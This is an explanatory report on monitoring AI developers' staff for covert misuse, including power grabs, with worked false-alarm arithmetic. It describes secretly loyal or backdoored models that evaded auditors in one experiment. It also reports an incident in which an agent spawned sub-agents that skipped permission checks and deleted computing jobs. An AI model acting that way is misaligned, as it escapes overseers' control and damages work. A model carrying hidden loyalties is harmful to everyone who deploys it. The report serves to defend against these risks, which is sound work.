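# Behavioral analytics and alert triage for detecting insider misuse of AI systems

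## What insider misuse of an AI system is and how monitoring software looks for it

Behavioral analytics means learning what people and machines normally do on a computer network and looking for activity that departs from it. It produces alerts, which are records or patterns that software has marked for further review. Alert triage means sorting those alerts into ones to close, watch or investigate. Security teams have worked this way for roughly a decade, mostly to catch people using stolen passwords and staff copying files they should not. The companies that build the most capable AI models can now also examine a newer kind of record, which shows what their own people ask the models to do.

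Staff at such a company use its models to write code, search internal documents and run experiments. They do much of this work through AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands and editing files. A session can leave a transcript, which is a stored record of the prompts, replies and any actions an agent took. An employee who used the models for an illegitimate purpose would probably leave traces in these transcripts, but the transcripts with traces would be mixed in with a very large number of ordinary ones.

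### Insiders and the harm they can do

*Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), counts as an insider anyone whom an organization has at some point trusted with access to its resources or with knowledge about them. Its examples include employees, vendors, custodians and repair staff. An AI developer's most important resources are its models, computing power and records, so its insiders include everyone with authorized access to any of these, from contractors to the chief executive.

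Contractors alone can be a large group of insiders. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback, and they generated around 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these people.

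Insider misuse of an AI system occurs when someone who is allowed to use a model asks it, through a tool the company provided, for help with something the company or the law does not permit. It differs from theft, sabotage and leaking because it need not involve removing anything from the company or damaging anything. At an AI developer, the main target of theft is the model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. Sabotage includes deleting code or spoiling a training run. Leaking means disclosing information to someone who should not have it, such as a rival or a foreign government.

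The standard categories don't fit this last act well. CISA defines an insider threat by harm to the organization, and an executive who used the company's models to gain power elsewhere might not harm the company at all. CISA revised its insider threat guide in September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive. That material is more about people who fool an organization with AI than about employees who misuse the AI their organization built.

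One person's conduct can combine several kinds of harm. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer over an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the engineer is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that a court filing also alleges the engineer used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia, and to learn which officials would most likely attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Ifeng reported in November 2026 that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. If the filing is right, the engineer combined ordinary spying with searches through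 a tool that OpenAI had given its employees.

### Why authorized use is harder to detect than a break-in

An intruder has to get past security controls, which tends to leave traces such as failed logins, a device new to the network, malicious code, or a connection to a strange address. An insider who misuses a model logs in with a valid password, from their usual laptop, to a tool they use every day. Insider threats can elude other security tools because they mimic authorized traffic, according to IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?*. When an insider misuses a model, the traffic actually is authorized. Mika Aalto, chief executive of the security company Hoxhunt, uses the phrase "needles in boxes of needles" for this problem in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*.

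Broad permissions make insider misuse harder to detect. AsiaOne reports that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could also see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because the company kept most of its code in a single repository. OpenAI responds that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. Still, when employees are allowed to view nearly everything, a log of who opened which file will contain few violations. The repository's complexity may once have deterred some would-be attackers, but AI agents can now sift through that much material.

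In such a setting, misuse differs from legitimate work mostly in purpose. File access logs contain very little evidence of purpose. Transcripts contain more because people tend to tell a model what they are trying to achieve, though someone hiding their purpose may give an innocent reason or none.

### One record, from log to decision

The example company is a fictional developer with 4,000 staff. One evening, an engineer there asks the internal assistant for the travel plans of three executives.

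Monitoring starts with a log, in which the assistant's servers store each transcript with the account name and the time. Without the log, the later steps have no data to analyze. Something similar happened with Anthropic's contractors. The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the software that blocked dangerous requests and the record of what that software would have flagged. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts. A check of them flagged 62, in which Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse, leaving aside deliberate tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's account.

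A detector, which is any program that scores records or marks them as suspicious, then reads the record. It may apply a fixed rule, such as one covering requests about executives' travel from anyone outside the executive office. It may compare the request with a baseline, a statistical description of what is normal for that engineer. Or it may pass the transcript to a reviewing model, a language model that judges whether a record needs attention. If the result crosses the company's threshold, the system raises an alert.

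A human reviewer then triages the alert, looking first for a quick explanation. If the engineer is organizing a team visit, for example, the reviewer may close the alert in two minutes. If the reviewer finds no explanation but nothing else looks odd, they may mark the account to watch. Software often does a first pass. According to ai.rud.is, a second-stage filter at Anthropic removes false positives from the output of the company's monitors and surfaces about 50 agent sessions a week for researchers to read.

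Reviewers can also dismiss a correct alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges this mistake in a related kind of review. Automated monitors had flagged some training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

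An alert that survives triage leads to an investigation. Investigators gather other records about the same person, perhaps file access, building entry and messages, and test innocent explanations against them. This is slow and intrudes on someone who may have done nothing wrong. A person with the necessary authority then decides whether to drop the matter, restrict the engineer's access, begin disciplinary proceedings or call the police.

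### Security operations centers and the growth of behavior analytics

In many large organizations this work belongs to a security operations center (SOC), a team, with its tools and procedures, that watches the organization's networks, computers and applications, investigates possible incidents and responds to them. Smaller organizations often pay an outside firm to do this.

A security operations center (SOC) works from logs. Firewalls, laptops and login servers each keep their own, and security information and event management (SIEM) software gathers them in one place. The simplest way to search them is with fixed rules that an analyst writes in advance, such as an alert for ten failed logins in a minute. Rules require few resources, and an analyst can explain exactly why one triggered an alert. But they catch only what someone anticipated, and an insider who stays within their permissions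 may never trigger one.

Behavior analytics was adopted to fill that gap, using methods marketers first developed to predict what customers would buy. The early form, user behavior analytics, tracked only people. In 2015 the research firm Gartner coined the term user and entity behavior analytics, or UEBA, for software that learns the normal activity of both people and "entities", such as servers, routers and other connected devices, and flags departures from it.

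According to IBM, a UEBA system builds its baselines using data from network equipment, security tools, login directories and sometimes human-resources systems. It then compares current activity with those baselines and gives each departure a risk score. In IBM's examples, several failed logins in a short time get a low score, while a user who plugs in multiple USB drives and downloads in an abnormal pattern gets a higher one. Analysts can keep the low-scoring alerts and watch whether they add up to a slow-moving threat over weeks, which matters because insiders have time to act gradually.

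Many SIEM products now include UEBA and run its baselines alongside the older rules. IBM, which sells this kind of security software, says that scoring helps teams avoid false positives, but it gives no error rates. People change projects, cover for colleagues and work odd hours before a deadline, so a departure from normal is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Misuse that resembles a person's daily work also won't show up as a departure.

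### Four measures of a detector

Judging such a system requires numbers. Suppose that ten of the example company's 4,000 staff misused a model last year, whether in minor or serious ways, and that a detector produced the following results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misused a model | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Did not | 40 | 3,950 | 3,990 |
| All staff | 48 | 3,952 | 4,000 |

The base rate is the share of all people who are misusing a model, here 10 of 4,000, or 0.25%. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent people it flags, 40 of 3,990, or about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged people who are real cases, 8 of 48, or about 17%.

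A detector can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision. In this example, it wrongly flags only 1% of innocent staff, but five of every six people it flags are innocent because innocent staff far outnumber those misusing the system. Precision drops further as misuse becomes rarer, and the most serious kinds of misuse are likely to be the rarest. A company can lower the threshold to catch more real cases, but this usually flags more innocent people too.

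All four measures can be calculated for records or for people, and the choice also matters. One person may produce thousands of records a year, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of records will eventually flag nearly everybody.

Recall is the hardest of the four to determine. Reviewers can count the false alarms they close, but nobody can count the misses directly, because the two people the detector missed look just like the other 3,950 in the company's records.

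### Monitoring people and monitoring agents

AI developers already run automated review over much of their internal traffic, but the published systems mainly watch the models for misalignment, which means pursuing ends that their developers did not intend. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes that read a model's internal activity, continues with a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and ends with a human response. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it had extended its offline monitoring, which examines transcripts after the fact, to most other forms of internal agent use. The company treats this monitoring as separate from ordinary security, and its Risk Report of February 2026 lists the monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, and security monitoring under different headings.

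The same transcripts can serve both purposes because they record both the employee's prompts and the agent's actions in response. When something goes wrong, investigators need both to work out who was responsible. ai.rud.is recounts an incident at Anthropic in which an employee, whose AI use the company was not logging, gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. The company learned of these agents only through the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists.

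Monitors for agents and monitors for people can use the same transcripts, but one detector may not be able to do both jobs. A monitor for agents generally checks whether the agent went beyond what the user wanted, so the user's instructions are the standard of good behavior. A monitor for people has to check whether those instructions were legitimate. An agent that faithfully carries out an illegitimate request would pass the first check but should fail the second.

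What a monitor reads also depends on its purpose. One of the two Anthropic monitors that ai.rud.is describes reads only the model's output. The other also reads the employee's prompt, but outside agent work and tool use it covered only about 0.02% of traffic, and did so inconsistently. An employee who only asked a model for advice would presumably fall in this thinly covered traffic. This coverage makes sense if the danger is an agent with tools, but it is much less suited to finding a scheming employee.

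AI developers therefore already have much of the data they need to monitor their own people, though they collected it largely for another reason. Could automated review of these records expose a covert power grab, meaning a hidden attempt by one person or a small group to use AI to gain control that no legitimate process gave them? And could it do so with few enough false alarms that reviewers still read each alert carefully?

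## Specifying which acts and traces the monitoring should catch

AI developers can't train a detector for covert power grabs on past cases, as banks can for fraud, because nobody has ever confirmed such a power grab. They have to start from an account of how one might happen and work out which steps would leave a record.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy. They are concerned with AI that outperforms top human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking.

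### Three ways AI could help a small group take power

Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and other workers, any of whom may refuse an order. A workforce of AIs loyal to one leader would remove that check. The loyalty could be open. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some staff ask for ethical limits too, but management argues successfully that these would hurt productivity. The system will then carry out unethical but legal requests, which might include giving the next model a hidden loyalty.

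A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into a model, to serve a particular person or group (the principal). *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a 2026 summary of work by Kwon and colleagues, describes loyalties ranging from narrow to broad. A model with a narrow loyalty might insert a specific flaw into code when it sees a password. A model with a broad one would look for chances to help its principal in every conversation and choose its own methods. Forethought describes one route to a coup in which an executive orders AI researchers to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which then pass it on to their successors. In this scenario, governments and armies eventually deploy those successors without knowing whom they serve.

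A small group could also keep the most capable models for itself. An executive might demand access without restrictions or monitoring, claiming that these slow down work or create legal liability, and might direct extra computing power to personal projects. That executive would then have better strategic advice and hacking tools than anyone who could object. Exclusive access also makes secret loyalties easier to create, because outsiders with weaker models would struggle to find them.

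### Why leaders of AI projects are the likeliest actors

Forethought thinks a coup would most likely come from leaders of AI projects, heads of state or military officials. Heads of state and military officials would appear in a developer's logs only if they used its systems or had help from someone inside. Project leaders are already insiders with great power over their companies, including over who gets access and computing resources, and employees would find it hard to refuse them. As AI takes over research, fewer employees will be left to notice what a leader is doing.

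*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 post, extends this worry to technical leads. Like executives, they can access the training systems and use "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual refusals. They can also bypass security and monitoring requirements, and AI will replace them later than most of their colleagues. The post also raises the concern that foreign governments may recruit people inside AI companies.

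A list of suspicious acts that includes only broken rules will miss much of what a leader could do. A chief executive can approve a restricted project that an engineer might have to break into, and can also enlist other people and rewrite the access rules. Security planners often picture a less powerful insider. *AI Integrity* (2026) includes a table of possible attackers that gives the insider's motives as ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance, and describes the insider as limited to individual access and expertise. That description fits a disgruntled engineer much better than a chief executive.

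### Objections to the scenario

One objection is that the coup scenario needs AI that does not exist yet. Forethought accepted this in April 2025, writing that all three routes depend on systems far more capable than those of the time, and that loyal workforces and secret loyalties also depend on governments or armies deploying them. In Forethought's later *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, Davidson writes that secret loyalties become dangerous once AI matches human experts in AI research. The objection concerns when a coup becomes possible, but it gives a company little reason to delay logging, since staff can already remove a model's refusals or start an unapproved training run.

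A secret loyalty may also be hard to build without colleagues noticing. Forethought judged that building one into a prominent model in 2025 would be very difficult because of the technical work involved. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) further trained existing Qwen-2.5 models to favor a principal under specific conditions. Auditors who could only question the models failed to tell them from normal ones at realistic levels of access. The experiment is good evidence that a loyalty can stay hidden from questioning. But it tested narrow loyalties in openly available models, so it is much weaker evidence that an executive could hide one from the people who train a company's main product.

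Other institutions might also stop a plot. Armies test what they buy, and rival developers' models could check each other's work, since one principal is unlikely to have corrupted them all. This protection weakens if one company gets far ahead, which is more likely than not, according to the post on secretly loyal AIs.

A leader could also switch the safeguards off. Forethought concedes this for many safeguards, but says that some, such as the terms of a government contract, need another party's consent to change. It also suggests that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. This is speculation about people nobody has observed, but if it is right, monitoring could prevent some attempts even where a determined leader could defeat it.

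According to the post on secretly loyal AIs, an attacker would probably get AI agents to do the technical work and would have to tell them what to build in fairly plain, specific language. Reviewers could therefore concentrate on messages from people, which should stay readable even if the agents' own work becomes too advanced to follow. This is a good reason to log every instruction to an agent, including those from executives. However, a researcher who builds a secretly loyal model to test detection methods, as Lamerton and Roger did, might write nearly the same instructions.

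### Acts, records and innocent lookalikes

A monitoring team can search its logs for particular acts, but not for "a coup". Most acts that might contribute to a covert power grab also have an ordinary explanation, and each has some part that no log would capture.

| Act | Record that would show it | Innocent work that looks the same | What leaves no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run that nobody approved | Job logs from the computing cluster, compared with approvals | Routine fine-tuning and quick experiments | The real purpose of a run with a vague description |
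| Assigning computing power to undeclared work | Allocation and spending records for each project | Confidential products and security research | Work on computers outside the company |
| Removing a model's refusals, or using a copy without them | Fine-tuning jobs and access logs for such copies | Tests of dangerous capabilities | What the person does with the answers |
| Building a secret loyalty into a model | Instructions to agents, training data, code history | Research on detecting hidden loyalties | Intent, when each change looks harmless alone |
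| Changing a public model's instructions without review | Version history and deployment logs | An urgent fix | A spoken order from a superior |
| Looking for weaknesses in government or military systems | Transcripts and agents' commands | Finding flaws in order to repair them | Whether someone keeps a flaw for later use |
| Planning against a government or a rival faction | Transcripts, especially over many sessions | Lobbying, policy research and fiction | Conversations in person |
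| Reserving the strongest model for a few people, or exempting them from logging | Changes to permissions and log settings | Limiting access to a dangerous model | What exempt people do afterward |

Forethought points out several of these lookalikes, including lobbying, the repair of security flaws, and research on auditing models. It suggests allowing such work by default, logging it, and later checking it against the person's official duties. Suppose someone at the example company removes the refusals from a copy of its newest model. A reviewer can close the alert quickly if that person is on the team that tests for biological risks and the team has a test scheduled that week, but needs an explanation if the person works in finance. The check works less well for executives, whose official duties can cover almost anything.

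The most useful acts to monitor are those that software can check by comparing two records, such as a training run and its approval, without guessing at anyone's motives. Forethought proposes a similar check for tampering with a finished model. As soon as training ends, the AI company computes a digital fingerprint, a short code derived from the model's weights, and keeps copies in several safe places. If a later fingerprint differs, someone has changed the weights. The fingerprint can't show who changed them or why, and it can't detect a secret loyalty that was already in the model when training ended.

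Large uses of computing power deserve particular attention. Forethought argues that they carry a greater risk of producing secret loyalties that others can't detect, or powerful models without refusals, and proposes requiring more people to approve them. They are much rarer than prompts, so a company can examine each one more closely.

Planning is harder to specify because much of it is legal. A session about winning over legislators could be ordinary lobbying, and reviewers would need some test of legitimacy to tell whether it is. Forethought adds that some misuse may be apparent only across many sessions, so a system that judges each transcript separately could miss it.

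### The change to Grok's instructions

In at least one public case, an insider secretly changed what a widely used model told people about politics. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives with each user's message. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

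xAI said that an employee had made the change, that it told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that it violated company policy. The employee had circumvented the existing review process for changes to prompts. The company promised further checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts and said that it would set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed. It did not name the employee or explain how the change got past review, and the motive remains unknown.

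*xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* notes that X users reported the chatbot's strange answers. The answers were easy to notice because they were so far off topic, and a subtler instruction might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Automatically comparing the live prompt with the last approved version could have raised an alert within minutes, whatever the prompt said. Reviewing transcripts of staff conversations with AI models might have found nothing, since the employee could have edited the prompt without asking a model for help.

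xAI's new measures had gaps of their own. In July 2025 the company blamed a line in the system prompt for a series of antisemitic posts by Grok. The software developer Simon Willison found that this line was missing from the history of prompts xAI had published, and called for the published copy to update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. The same applies to internal logs, which are much less reliable if someone has to remember, or choose, to fill them in.

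Another incident that month shows how hard it can be to infer intent from a model's behavior. Users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. A deliberately planted loyalty could look the same from outside. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would need the training data, the code history and the instructions staff gave while building the model.

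Nobody has shown that the change in May or the recording device at OpenAI was part of an attempt to seize power. These cases can help a company test whether it would notice particular acts, but they include no example of the whole pattern that a covert power grab would produce.

### Power that builds up without a suspicious act

A small group might also gain power without anyone breaking a rule. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, warns about "undetected power accumulation" inside AI companies. A company might keep its best systems for internal use, and those systems might speed up its research until it was far ahead of everyone else. The people in control could then gain enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions, suddenly or gradually. The report acknowledges a large gap in public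 information about how companies use AI internally, so this is a scenario to prepare for rather than an observed trend.

Each step along the way might have a sensible justification, so an alert on any one of them would probably be a false alarm. The monitoring therefore also has to track totals over months, such as the number of people who can use the strongest model and the share of computing power that the top few people control. Stix and colleagues also recommend written policies on who may use the most advanced internal systems and under what conditions. Monitoring depends on such policies because an analyst can't identify an unapproved use unless the company has written down which uses it approves.

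### Indicators proposed for regulators

Some of these totals could go to governments. California and New York require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but let them decide most of the details. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose a fuller standard in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They group the evidence about insiders under means, motive and opportunity.

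For means, companies would report how much more their internal models help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons than public models do, and whether the models refuse clearly harmful requests from authorized staff. For motive, they would describe background checks for high-risk jobs, list security violations whether or not anyone meant harm, and give the number of people flagged as possible risks. For opportunity, they would report how many employees and contractors have each level of access, how many can use models with reduced safety filters, and whether the company logs all interactions and checks the logs for unusual patterns. Under the proposal, this information would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a malicious insider could exploit the details.

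The access counts would help a regulator notice the kind of concentration that Stix and colleagues describe. But the main harms listed in the proposal are sabotage of AI research, theft of model weights, and catastrophic misuse such as bioweapons or large cyberattacks, and a seizure of power is not among them. The proposal also covers malicious changes to models, which would include secret loyalties, but an executive's use of a model for political planning does not clearly fit anywhere in it.

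Delaney and colleagues also ask less about monitoring people than about monitoring AI. If a company uses AI to watch its models for misbehavior, they want it to report what share of known bad behavior the monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms. For insiders, they ask how the monitoring works, whether it logs all interactions and whether it looks for unusual patterns, but they do not ask for either rate. A company could answer yes to every question about coverage even if its system produces far more alerts than its reviewers can read.

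## Calculating how many false alarms the reviewers will face

A company can estimate how many alerts a detector will produce before switching it on. It can easily count the records and people the detector will examine, and tests can give rough values for recall and the false-positive rate. Nobody knows the base rate of covert power grabs, so the company has to try several guesses and see how much the estimate changes.

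### Precision and the base rate

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a cause once someone has observed its effect. Here the cause is misuse and the effect is an alert. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Among N people, b × N are misusing a model, and the detector flags r × b × N of them. The other (1 − b) × N are innocent, and it flags f × (1 − b) × N of those. Dividing the flagged real cases by everyone flagged gives precision, and N cancels out:

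precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When misuse is rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so precision depends on how the false positive rate f compares with b × r, the base rate times recall. If f is ten times b × r, about one flagged person in eleven is a real case. Better recall can't help much, because raising it from 50% to 100% only doubles b × r, while a better detector might cut f a hundredfold.

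*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to computer security. Its example is a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Grouped in tens, the records make 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. If it caught every intrusion but had a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, because there would be roughly 100 false alarms a day and two real ones.

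Axelsson concluded that a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize intrusions. The anomaly detectors with published results at the time had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. More than twenty years later, Erbacher's *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate needs to be.

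Axelsson assumed that attacks are brief but acknowledged that someone who misuses an account for a long time could affect far more records. An insider's activity might be spread over months of sessions, so the company needs to do the calculation both for sessions and for people.

### Counting sessions

The example company's 4,000 staff produce 2 million recorded sessions a day, or 500 each, mostly because agents start other agents. The company has 10 reviewers who can each examine 20 alerts a day, or 200 in total. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of sessions would give them 2,000 false alerts a day, ten times what they can handle. The reviewers can keep up only if that rate falls to 0.01% or lower.

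Even then, nearly every alert would be false. Suppose that two people a year seriously misuse the models and that each leaves traces in 50 sessions, for a total of 100 relevant sessions among 730 million. If the detector flags 90 of them, the reviewers will receive those 90 true alerts mixed with 73,000 false ones, or about one true alert for every 800 false ones. The average employee would be the subject of 18 false alerts a year. Session counts are therefore useful for planning the reviewers' workload, but a single flagged session is very weak evidence that an employee has misused the models.

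### Counting people

Now suppose the company combines each person's sessions into one judgment a year, with a recall of 90%.

| Real cases | Yearly false-positive rate | Innocent people flagged per year | Real cases flagged per year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a year | 1% | 40 | 1.8 | 4% |
| 2 a year | 0.1% | 4 | 1.8 | 31% |
| 1 in ten years | 1% | 40 | 0.09 | 0.2% |
| 1 in ten years | 0.1% | 4 | 0.09 | 2% |

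With two cases a year and a 1% rate, the company would investigate about 42 people, which ten reviewers could manage. The bottom half of the table is probably more realistic for covert power grabs, since two a year at one company would be an extraordinary number.

These rates have to be yearly. If a monthly check wrongly flags 1% of innocent staff, the yearly figure could be anywhere from 1%, if the check flags the same people every month, to about 11%, if each month's errors are independent. In a well-known estimate, the Association for Computing Machinery warned that a proposed US system for finding terrorists could wrongly identify 3 million citizens a year, even if it misclassified only 0.1% of records each month. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003) pointed out in *Information Awareness* that this estimate assumes each month's errors are largely independent, which is unlikely and could inflate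 the total as much as tenfold.

Governments have faced the same problem with lie detectors. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a hypothetical example in which 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, take a test more accurate than polygraph research supports. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If they set it to fail fewer people, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. The council noted that any test with similar accuracy would have this trade-off, so it also applies to software that reads transcripts.

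Language models show the same pattern. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, a 2025 paper, tested two models on 385 logs, four of which contained insider threats. Both models found all four. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also flagged about 10% of the innocent logs, for a precision of 9%, and GPT-4o flagged 45%, for a precision of 2%. Current models are much more capable, but about 1% of those logs were real threats, twenty times the share in the top half of the table, and precision falls as that share falls.

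A company choosing a detector should therefore ask for its false-positive rate as well as its overall score. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test built on a simulated organization, DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B got the same score for their verdicts, but DeepSeek wrongly flagged 2.1% of a baseline group and Llama wrongly flagged 81.3%.

Examining fewer people can also help. Suppose the company applies its 1% detector only to the 200 people who can start large training runs or change who has access to models, and that one of the two yearly cases is among them. The detector would flag about two innocent people a year, and precision would rise from 4% to 31%, the same gain as cutting the false-positive rate tenfold. However, it would miss the other case. That may be acceptable when looking for covert power grabs, because project leaders and senior technical staff are the people most likely to attempt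 them.

### Adding evidence across sessions

Several weak signs together can be strong evidence, even if each proves little alone. The calculation is easiest with odds, the ratio of the chance that someone is misusing a model to the chance that they are not. Each new sign multiplies the odds by r / f, which is how many times more common the sign is among real cases than among innocent people.

With two real cases among 4,000 staff, the odds that any one person is misusing a model start at about 1:2,000. If half of those misusing a model show a particular sign during the year, but only 5% of innocent staff do, the sign multiplies the odds by ten, to 1:200. Three such signs bring the odds to 1:2, a probability of about 33%, and a fourth brings them to 5:1, or 83%.

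*Knowing Who to Watch* (Chivers, Clark and colleagues, 2010) describes a system for detecting slow attacks that works this way. It keeps a running probability for each person or machine and updates it after every suspicious event, so the organization does not have to store years of detailed records. The system can use an event even when several people might have caused it, because the same person may be among the suspects for later events. Chivers and colleagues intend the probability only to trigger closer investigation.

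Waiting for more signs means missing people who never show them. If three signs each appear independently in half of real cases, only one case in eight will show all three. Waiting also gives an insider more time. In simulations of conventional security software, *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) found that a stricter threshold for confirming alerts raised precision from 35% to 46%, but lowered recall from 91% to 75% and tripled the average detection time.

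The multiplication also assumes that the signs are independent. An employee who asks for three executives' travel plans will probably also ask about their meetings and hotels, whether the employee is organizing a team visit or spying on them. Multiplying the odds by ten for each of these requests would make an innocent organizer look almost certainly guilty.

Evidence about a person's contacts can also reduce false alarms. Jensen and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in groups of five, with 2% of the groups made up of wrongdoers. Software scored each person separately, then averaged that score with the scores of their contacts. Innocent people with unusually high scores tended to have low-scoring contacts, so averaging corrected many errors, and the combined scores did better at every threshold.

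This might help expose a small group plotting together, but it would do almost nothing against an executive who works alone with AI agents. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge the weakness with lone actors and warn that the software may also make the same error about everyone in a group. At an AI developer, everyone on a confidential security project could receive a high score for the same innocent reason, and averaging would make each of them look more suspicious.

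### Passing alerts through several checks

A company can also run its checks in sequence, using the slow, expensive ones only on cases that cheaper ones have flagged. Doctors do the same when they order a biopsy after a suspicious mammogram.

Suppose the example company uses a simple classifier that flags 95% of real cases and 10% of innocent staff over a year. A reviewing model then examines the flagged people, and a human reviewer examines those the model doesn't clear. Each reviewer keeps 90% of the real cases it receives and clears 90% of the innocent people, if its mistakes are independent of earlier ones. The last two columns show what happens if half of the innocent people the classifier flags do confidential work that looks suspicious to every check.

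| After this check | Real cases left | Innocent people left, independent mistakes | Precision | Innocent people left, shared mistakes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 1.90 | 400 | 0.5% | 400 | 0.5% |
| Reviewing model | 1.71 | 40 | 4% | 220 | 0.8% |
| Human reviewer | 1.54 | 4 | 28% | 202 | 0.8% |

If the checks make independent mistakes, precision rises from 0.5% to 28%, while recall falls from 95% to 77%. The human reviewer adds almost nothing to precision if the mistakes are shared, but still loses one real case in ten. Recall may fall less if the checks tend to miss the same real cases, since a case the classifier has already missed can't be lost again.

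Language models share many mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared the errors models made when choosing the better of two answers. Ten model judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 judges with unrelated errors. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

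A more expensive model may also fail to correct a cheaper one's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper kind of grading model, so passing cases from the cheaper model to a language model gained little. None of these experiments involved insider misuse, where the overlap in errors could be larger or smaller. Still, a company should not estimate how often two reviewing models will both be wrong by multiplying their error rates.

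Hossain and colleagues got more independent information by mixing leading models with weaker ones, but the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than the vote of the three leading models alone. Giving the next check different evidence is probably more useful than using a different model. If a transcript seems to show someone building a secretly loyal model, another model reading the same transcript will probably agree. A record that the company approved the work as research could settle the question.

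### Setting the threshold

Reviewer capacity limits how low the company can set the threshold for an alert. At the example company, reviewers can handle a false-positive rate of at most 0.01% of sessions. If an automated second check clears 90% of the false alerts, the detector can run at 0.1%, though the check also lowers recall. Spare capacity is a reason to review lower-scoring alerts, but it does not make them more likely to be real.

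The costs of the two kinds of mistake give another way to choose. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, M the harm that investigating a real case would prevent, and A the harm done by investigating an innocent person. Investigation is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × A, which means when

p > A / (A + M)

If missing a case of misuse is as harmful as a false accusation, the company should investigate only when misuse is more likely than not. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, a 1% probability of misuse is enough to justify investigating.

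The value of A depends on what the company does next. Reading another ten minutes of a transcript does little harm to an innocent employee, while suspending them could damage their career. One alert can therefore justify further reading but not action against the employee, so the company needs a separate threshold for each step.

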